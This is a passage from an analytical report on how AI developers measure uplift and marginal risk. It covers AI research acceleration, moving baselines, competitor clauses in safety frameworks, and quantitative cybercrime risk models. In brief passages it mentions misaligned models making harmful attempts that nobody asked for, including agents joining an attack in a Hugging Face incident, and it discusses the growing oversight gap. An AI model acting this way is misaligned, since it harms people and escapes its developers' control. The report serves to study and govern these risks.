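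Google's distinction is sensible, because a second model can add to the risk from misalignment even when it adds little to the risk from misuse. A criminal who already has one capable model gains little from another that is no better. But suppose each model carries out 10 million tasks, and one task in a million leads to a harmful attempt that nobody asked for. One model then produces ten attempts, and two produce twenty.

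The calculation changes if the new model replaces the old one. If it takes over all 10 million tasks and has half the propensity to attempt an attack, the number of attempts falls from ten to five, and releasing it reduces the risk as long as its attempts are no more likely to succeed or to do serious damage. If its attempts are twice as likely to succeed, the benefit disappears. Evaluators can therefore compare a misaligned model with existing ones, but they have to consider its propensity and how much work it will do, as well as its capability.

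Human workers are another possible baseline, since people also cheat and steal when they cannot finish a job honestly. A fair comparison would give human testers the same impossible tasks and count how many broke the rules. It would also have to account for scale, because no company has tens of thousands of employees work on the same test at once.

Developers do not yet have the data for most of these comparisons. Even the Hugging Face incident, which investigators studied in unusual detail, does not show which of the two models was more dangerous. The research model accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, but that share depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched as well as how likely each kind was to join the attack.

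## Can uplift measure how much AI speeds up AI research?

A model that helps its developer build the next model may not cause harm directly, but it could make every other danger harder to manage. Google therefore covers AI research and misalignment in the same part of its safety policy, and describes research ability as a risk factor for both misuse and loss of control. The fear is a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces still better ones, and people direct less and less of the work.

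The danger comes mainly from the pace of research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that dangerous abilities might arrive before defences against them, and that governments already take years to respond to a new technology. Safety research may also be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. Inside a company, faster work could widen what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. If AI raises a team's output from 100 code changes a week to 400, while the number people can review rises from 100 to 150, 250 changes a week go unreviewed. The gap could also shrink, because AI agents leave detailed logs and can help check the work.

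AI research is an unusual case of uplift because the people who gain ability are the developer's own staff, who mean no harm, and what any one of them does on a given day need not be dangerous. The baseline is clear, since a trial can compare the same researchers with and without AI to measure how much faster they work. But the harm depends on how fast the whole field moves, which such a trial does not measure.

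### Assistance and automation

AI can speed up research by helping researchers or by replacing them. Google has a threshold for AI research in each case, one for acceleration and one for full automation, and it recommends stronger protection against theft at the automation level. It expects acceleration to come from many models built into a company's way of working, so a thief who took one model would get only part of the benefit. But a model that could replace a whole team might let anyone with enough computing power quickly develop far more capable systems.

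Uplift describes assistance well but stops working at full automation. Suppose AI does some share of a researcher's work in almost no time, and the researcher does the rest at the old speed:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share done by AI)

A researcher works twice as fast when AI does half the work, 10 times as fast when it does 90% and 100 times as fast when it does 99%. At 100% the speedup has no finite value, because the researcher does none of the work.

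The formula also shows that large accelerations could come before full automation. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility in arguing that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

### The 2025 developer trial

The best-known trial found that AI slowed programmers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the team at METR randomly decided whether to allow AI for each task, so each programmer served as their own control. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features,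 and models from Anthropic.

The researchers measured the proportional change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) ÷ (average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A one-hour task therefore took about 71 minutes with AI, which is an uplift ratio for speed of 0.84. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

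Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, but many of the likely causes were specific to this setting. The programmers knew their code extremely well, the projects had strict quality standards, and fewer than half the participants had used Cursor before. The trial provides little evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code, and its tools are now obsolete. Its more lasting result is that experienced programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points.

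### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (95% interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). It also said these figures were unreliable and that it would have to change the trial's design.

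The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

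A trial can miss a large speed-up if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours unaided. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68. If the developer submits only those six, the trial will show no speed-up.

Developers' time was harder to record when they used agents, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that developers were likely faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but it could not say by how much.

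Each alternative design has a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop participants from choosing their own, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent them from withholding tasks, but it would put off even more of the people who rely on AI most. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

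### From code to finished software

Even a trial that measured task time perfectly might not show whether finished work arrives sooner. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, as they adopted three generations of AI tools, ranging from autocomplete to agents that work unattended. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

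| Measure of activity | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times (+180%) |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (+50%) |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times (+30%) |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

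output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where both inputs start at 1. If human effort stays the same, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier rather than running a randomised trial, so some of the increase could come from people adopting AI just as they began a busy project. When they applied the same method to coding tools without AI, they found no jump that undermined their results. They could not measure software quality directly, but in four large app stores the number of new apps grew while total use of new apps did not.

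The same caution applies to figures from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, each researcher's effective output more than doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Scarce computing power is another bottleneck in AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas in experiments. Companies can relieve the human bottlenecks by automating review as well, but human review is also a safeguard in this field. Removing it could increase output and widen the oversight gap.

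### Asking the staff

Surveys cost little and don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart adds little value if the project never needed it.

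Value is closer to what matters for the pace of research, though it is harder to judge. Also, only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

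AI companies have relied on weaker surveys than this. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and METR's review of the February risk report concluded that the report's survey results provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about a later figure, including over what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR recommends larger samples, questions about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the staff.

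### Comparing with past progress

Another approach is to measure whether models are improving faster than they used to, instead of studying individuals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They relied partly on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

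The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices made in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The index also covers mostly well-defined tasks. METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative.

Working out how much of the change AI caused is harder still. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. An earlier case shows why this is difficult. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up on some of its measures at about the time developers introduced reasoning models. Several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.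 A comparison with historical rates would show the same acceleration whether a new training method or AI doing the research had caused it.

If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

- Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
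- Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments is unchanged, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close to the estimate of 10 that Cotra calls very uncertain. Their report is weak support for it, because people have badly misjudged their own speed-up before. The calculation does show how a tenfold gain in labour could produce only a twofold gain in progress, much as the increase in code led to a smaller increase in software releases.

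Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from helping, but that the shortage could still slow progress later.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Before a model learns to follow instructions, it learns to predict text. Its average error at this stage, called pretraining loss, is the logarithm of its perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

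Two days later, METR published an analysis of the data, which covered 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The sharp fall might reflect a backlog of human work and unused computing power, according to gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then released a model that its president described as two years of research coming together. The post treats this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. The fall therefore does not mean that AI made OpenAI's researchers seven times as productive.

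Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's response to the proposal, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A company could use AI to make reinforcement learning far more effective without changing its loss curve.

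The cause of an acceleration may not matter to someone worried only about pace, because governments have equally little time to adapt. But it matters a great deal for forecasting, because a backlog runs out, while help from AI could grow as the models improve.

By late 2026, the main estimates differed widely, largely because they measured different things.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
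|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Time per task, early 2025 | 19% longer |
| METR, follow-up trial | Time per task, from August 2025 | 4% to 18% shorter, probably an underestimate |
| METR, survey | Self-reported speed | 3 times |
| METR, survey | Self-reported value | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | Software releases | 1.3 times |
| METR, Anthropic assessment | Pace of model improvement | About 2 times |
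| Cotra | Research labour, inferred from that pace | About 10 times |
| Cotra and colleagues | Rate at which OpenAI's loss fell | 7.1 times |

Only the two trials used random assignment, and neither provides a reliable estimate for the agents that researchers now use.

### A developer's own progress as evidence

Google argues that a developer can partly avoid these problems by watching whether its own research speeds up. Google does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. If its own researchers, who have every reason to get the most out of a model, are not making faster progress, other people probably won't either. Google therefore allows itself to use evidence of its own progress alongside formal tests. This approach would not work for misuse, because attackers may put far more effort into getting dangerous help from a model than the company puts into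 testing it.

The argument is sound as long as Google is right about its rivals, but it would weaken if another company had more computing power or was better at building models into its work. It also relies on a company interpreting its own data candidly, which outsiders usually cannot check. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, where Anthropic also wrote that exceeding 2 was plausible.

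That small difference mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold itself, and Cotra thought it already had.

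Even when it is reported candidly, this kind of evidence arrives late. Google's acceleration level applies once a model has been used to speed up progress, so a company may not realise it has reached that level until the faster research is well under way.

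## What should AI be compared with when the baseline keeps moving?

A novice who wanted help with a harmful task had a search engine in 2021 and has free chatbots in 2026. A new model may therefore add little to the help already available, even though AI as a whole has added a great deal. Whether a company counts the new model as dangerous can depend on whether it uses 2021 or 2026 as the baseline.

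### The baselines in use

Some companies fix the baseline at a particular year. For biology, OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A developer can also compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mainly compares the model with GPT-5.2 Thinking, because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. How much a model improves on its predecessor therefore depends on the release schedule as well as on technical progress.

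| Baseline | Example | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed year | OpenAI: tools of 2021 for biology, its researchers in 2024 for AI research | Nothing |
| A world without generative AI | Google: all misuse thresholds | Changes other than generative AI |
| Tools available now | Microsoft: current tools and information, including open-weight models | Any new public tool |
| The developer's previous model | OpenAI: GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.2 | The developer's own releases |
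| A rival's model | OpenAI and Google: when deciding which safeguards are enough | The rival's releases |

The first two baselines, the past and a present without AI, are easy to confuse. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment alone raised an unaided novice's chance of success at some task from 2% in 2021 to 4% in 2026, and AI raises it to 8%. The chance is then four times what it was in 2021, but only twice what it would be in 2026 without AI. The second figure isolates AI's contribution, but nobody can observe a 2026 without AI. Researchers approximate it by giving a control group today's internet with AI tools blocked, although AI has written many of today's web pages.

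A fixed baseline is easier to keep where a company has records. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research applies if a model brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI. This keeps the baseline from drifting. If progress sped up by 40% every year, a comparison with the previous year would never show a doubling, but after two years progress would be 1.96 times as fast as at the start.

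Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. The name is imprecise, since GPT-4 came out that year. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

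One company may use both fixed and moving baselines at different stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic at that time used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge a model's risk before safeguards, but allowed itself to consider rivals when deciding which safeguards to require. OpenAI's policy has the same structure. Under it, a model can be highly dangerous relative to 2021 and still need weaker protection because of what other companies have released.

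### How small steps add up

Suppose 2% of attempts at some attack succeed before AI, and each of six successive models raises the rate by one percentage point.

| Best model available | Success rate | Ratio to predecessor | Ratio to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | – | – |
| First | 3% | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| Second | 4% | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| Third | 5% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 6% | 1.20 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 7% | 1.17 | 3.5 |
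| Sixth | 8% | 1.14 | 4.0 |

If six successive models each add the same amount of uplift, and the total increase over the pre-AI baseline is fourfold, the sixth model is only a 1.14-fold increase on the fifth. A company that had promised stronger safeguards at a twofold uplift would introduce them with the second model if it used the pre-AI baseline, and never if it compared each model with the last. Comparing each model with the last also makes later models look safer than earlier ones, because the same addition is measured against a larger baseline each time.

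Measuring the difference in percentage points removes that last distortion but not the underlying problem. A company that acted only on rises of two points would still never act, because each new model adds only one. If it had released only the second, fourth and sixth models, it would have acted every time. Frequent small releases can therefore keep a company below its own threshold even though the total rise is the same.

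The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for cases where many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot. Alaga and Chen want developers to state which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

One of Google's rules gives some protection against risk creep. To decide whether a new model version needs a full assessment, Google compares it with the last version that had one, which may not be the previous one. Suppose the six models in the example were successive versions of one model, and a two-point rise counted as material. The first would need a full assessment because it was new, and the third and fifth would need one because each was two points above the last version assessed. Google would judge all three against a world without generative AI. In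 practice, Google uses general benchmarks and judgement to decide what is material, so the protection depends heavily on how large a change it is willing to overlook.

### Marginal and absolute risk

If 1,000 people attempted the attack in the example, 80 would succeed with the sixth model, an absolute risk of 8%. Sixty of those successes would be due to AI, including ten due to the sixth model's improvement over the fifth. These numbers are useful for different decisions. A company that withheld the sixth model would prevent only ten successful attacks, because attackers would still have the fifth. A government deciding whether society needs better defences should consider all 80.

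Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence to calculate an absolute probability from, but a comparison can be meaningful without one. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *MARIA* for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. Often nobody knows the right answers needed to score either system, but organisations can still compare the two.

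This reasoning is only as reassuring as the baseline's track record. A bank that replaces a long-established procedure has years of tolerable results to compare against, but a developer that compares a new model with one from six months earlier has little such history. Attackers may not yet have learned to use the older model well.

A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, argues that it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies might not be able to keep to it without shared standards. A fixed baseline also ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. These drawbacks are better reasons to report a second figure alongside the fixed one than to drop the fixed one.

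### When a rival's model is already available

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research group, found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The practice had grown quickly. In 2023, Anthropic said it would loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds without equivalent protection, while pressing the US government to regulate. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google had no such clause, but both companies added one in 2025.

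OpenAI's version has the most conditions, including the promise to stay more protective than the rival. The company must also "rigorously confirm" that the rival has a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Even without this clause, OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Google likewise lists other public models as one factor among several and sets none of OpenAI's conditions.

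Meta's "uniquely enable" test had a similar effect in a different way. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would strictly meet the test, because attackers could use the other one.

The case for these clauses is that a safeguard does little good if attackers can easily go elsewhere, and safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company that pays this cost while its rivals do not may lose customers to less careful developers. (The rewrite in that title could also change OpenAI's clause.)

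Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could establish the facts it would need. Developers struggle to tell whether their own models have crossed a threshold, and they know less about anyone else's. A rival's published results may come from different tests or exaggerate what its model can do, and some of the rival's safeguards may be secret or invisible from outside. Competitive pressure makes a company more likely to overrate a rival's model or underrate its safeguards, because either error can justify spending less on the company's own safeguards.

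Even with perfect information, a second unsafe model adds no risk of misuse only if attackers know about the first one, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both. The first two conditions may fail for an attacker who uses only the best-known chatbot, or who cannot run an open model on his own computer. The third condition is the least likely to hold, because one model may be better at planning and another less likely to refuse.

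For harms to ordinary users, the number of users matters more than whether an unsafe model already exists. Suppose a chatbot with 5 million users has no safeguards against dangerous health advice, and a company with 500 million users drops its own safeguards to match. The company could truthfully say that an equally unsafe chatbot was already available, but the number of people exposed would rise from 5 million to 505 million.

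The clauses could also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than its rival, but the rival may keep weakening its safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 90%, OpenAI could drop to 91% and still keep that promise, while the share of dangerous requests getting through rose from 1% to 9%. OpenAI would still have to show that this did not meaningfully increase overall risk, so the protection depends heavily on how strictly it interprets "meaningfully".

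### Does marginal risk excuse too much?

Some critics object to the whole approach. They argue that if AI companies are together creating an unacceptable danger, no company should be able to excuse its part by saying that the others would create most of it anyway. People do not usually accept this defence from someone who endangers other people's lives.

The arithmetic supports the critics on one point: a developer's marginal risk looks smaller the more reckless its competitors are. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Without the tenth developer it would be 61%, so the tenth adds only about four percentage points, and the same is true of each of the others. If the other nine were perfectly safe, the tenth would add ten points.

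Other industries tend to compare in the opposite direction. Under one principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor's aircraft had killed more people. They also give a legal example in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill without his mine, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

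Anthropic gives the main reply in its 2026 policy. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. It now considers this a collective action problem, in which one company's restraint may achieve little and could do harm, because if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore lists what it will do regardless of others separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit to following the second list on its own.

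In the example, a developer that withdrew would lower the risk only from 65% to 61% if the other nine carried on as before. If its withdrawal persuaded four of them to stop, the risk would fall to 41%. Influence could also raise the risk, because one company's weaker promises might give others a reason to weaken theirs. The dispute is therefore partly about how much a leading developer influences its rivals, and there is little evidence on that.

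Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks its own contribution is small. If it concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish the benefits of continuing, what it knows about competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, must all approve it.

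Supporters also say that the earlier promise was weaker than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Karnofsky (2026) says that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though readers could easily take the policy as binding. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

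These replies justify considering marginal risk in a single company's decision, but they do not make the total risk acceptable. If each company reports only the risk it adds, nobody is responsible for the total. Anthropic's duty to disclose the total improves on this, although the company does not promise to stop at any particular level of total risk if its competitors keep going.

### When the control group uses AI too

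The moving baseline is a practical problem for researchers who run uplift trials. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews from the summer of 2025 with 16 people who had experience of such studies. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.) The interviews covered 16 studies, including six on biology, with a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the results may miss problems in companies' internal trials.

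One worry was that people in the control group would use AI anyway. An interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who do not receive the drug usually cannot get it elsewhere. Anyone with internet access can open a chatbot, and a search engine may show an AI answer that the user didn't request. Participants who know one another can also pass on what they learned from a model.

Uplift looks smaller when members of the control group secretly use AI. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 30% succeed with it, so the true uplift ratio is 3. If three in ten members of the control group use AI and benefit as much as the group given it, the control group's success rate rises to 16%. The measured ratio falls to 1.9, and the difference falls from 20 percentage points to 14.

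The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking sites on the network, keeping the groups apart, and letting people admit to cheating after the study without penalty. But if those who confess are excluded, the control group is no longer a random sample, because the people who cheat may be the most determined or the most stuck.

The model can also change during the study. One interviewee working on a hacking study noticed that nominally the same model had begun to refuse many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If a model adds 20 points to the success rate before an update and 10 points after it, and half the participants use each version, the measured effect will be 15 points, which is wrong for both versions. Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers give researchers access to frozen versions for the length of a study.

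Even a frozen model may give more uplift later, because people learn to use it. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for a complete beginner with AI, but thought the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Another complained that people confuse how well users do with a model today with how well they might do a few years after release. Trials mostly measure current performance, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well users might do later, particularly if it plans to publish the weights, which it cannot withdraw.

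Researchers also cannot easily repeat a trial when a new model appears. They can rerun an automated benchmark in hours, but a human study needs new participants, and fewer people may be willing to go without AI. METR had to redesign its trial of programmers partly for that reason.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, which is what the comparison group can use during the study, from the baseline, which is what the result is interpreted against. The two should match, so a control group without AI suits a pre-AI baseline. To measure what a new model adds to the present world, researchers should give the control group the AI tools that people already use. Their use of these tools, which would otherwise count as contamination, is then part of the design. A trial with both kinds of control group could report uplift against both baselines, but it would need more participants.

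### How fast the baseline moves in each field

A post-AI baseline moves with every important AI release. How fast a pre-AI baseline moves varies widely between fields, because it depends on how quickly people without AI, their tools and their targets change.

In biology, the baseline moves slowly. Cells grow no faster than they did in 2021, and people still need practice to handle them. The control group's result in the 2025 laboratory trial may therefore remain informative for years, even though the AI group's result is already out of date. Defences also improve slowly, because a new vaccine needs testing and manufacture however quickly AI helps to design it. Google cites the difficulty of building defences against some CBRN threats as one reason a leaked model could be so damaging.

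Cybersecurity changes much faster. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for the High level of hacking ability. Less than six months later, on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the next level up. Britain's largest human trial became outdated just as quickly, because agents solved all its challenges within months. Targets also change because software makers repair flaws and defenders use the same models as attackers.

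Attackers' gain from AI after accounting for defenders' gain is sometimes called net uplift. Suppose half of all targets have an exploitable flaw and an unaided attacker can exploit it 10% of the time, so the attacker succeeds against 5% of targets. AI then triples the attacker's success rate against flawed targets to 30%, but it also helps defenders find and fix flaws, leaving only a fifth of targets vulnerable. The attacker now succeeds against 6% of targets, a net uplift of only 1.2 (6% divided by 5%).

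An uplift trial would give a different answer. If researchers tested attackers with and without AI against today's better-defended targets, those with AI would succeed 6% of the time and those without it 2%, a ratio of 3. The trial would correctly measure how much AI helps attackers, but it wouldn't show that unaided attackers used to succeed more often. A capture-the-flag challenge doesn't measure defenders' gains at all, because its flaw stays unpatched for every participant.

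Net uplift is an average, so it can hide large differences between targets. An organisation that installs no updates does not benefit from them, so attackers with AI succeed against 15% of targets like it, three times as many as before. Hospitals and small firms that depend on old equipment may be in this position. A repair can even help attackers for a while, because comparing the old and new versions of a program may reveal a flaw they can use against people who have not updated.

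If defenders receive a model some months before attackers do, they can use it to repair flaws first. If both receive it on the same day, attackers need only one opening, while defenders must find the flaw, test a repair and persuade people to install it. When OpenAI first warned about Astra, it said such models can strengthen defences but also enable attacks of unprecedented speed and scale. Google cites automated defence and social adaptation as reasons not to require its highest levels of theft protection for models that help hackers. That judgement depends on defenders adopting the tools, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British officials saw in autumn 2026 suggests that adoption has been uneven.

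In persuasion, the baseline also depends on the audience, which can change. People who have seen many AI-written messages may learn to distrust them, or may come to trust them more as they get used to asking chatbots for advice. Google relies on "social defenses" and the slower pace of harm when it recommends only moderate protection for highly manipulative models. Experiments so far cannot show whether this confidence is justified, because almost all of them tested new models on new audiences. Researchers could separate changes in audiences from changes in models by testing the same frozen model on a fresh sample of the public each year. If the model's effect shrank, audiences would be adapting.

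## What could replace or supplement uplift?

An uplift study can estimate how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success. Anyone deciding what to do about a model also needs to know how many attacks to expect and how much harm they would cause. Some researchers would keep uplift as one part of a larger calculation. Others would judge a model without comparing people who have AI with people who don't.

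### Quantitative risk models

The most detailed of these calculations concerns cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they multiplied four quantities:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

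For ransomware attacks on small businesses, they assumed that without AI ten criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage each time:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The 6.4% is itself the product of the estimated success rates for each stage, because the attackers must succeed at every one. Four of the stages have rates of 65%, 90%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 42%, and the remaining stages lower the product to 6.4%.

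Murray and colleagues then estimated how these quantities change as AI improves. They used two sets of 40 hacking tasks, ranked by difficulty, as a scale of AI ability. They asked nine cybersecurity experts what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible totals.

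This took 50 estimates per expert for a single scenario, so the human experts covered only ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different specialists. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound, so if three of the four quantities were 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low.

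Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025, most of all for amateur phishing. It was significantly higher again with AI that could solve every task in the tests. Models have improved so much since late 2025 that the second set of estimates is probably now more relevant.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce harm. The simulated experts reasoned that it would get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models calculate an average as

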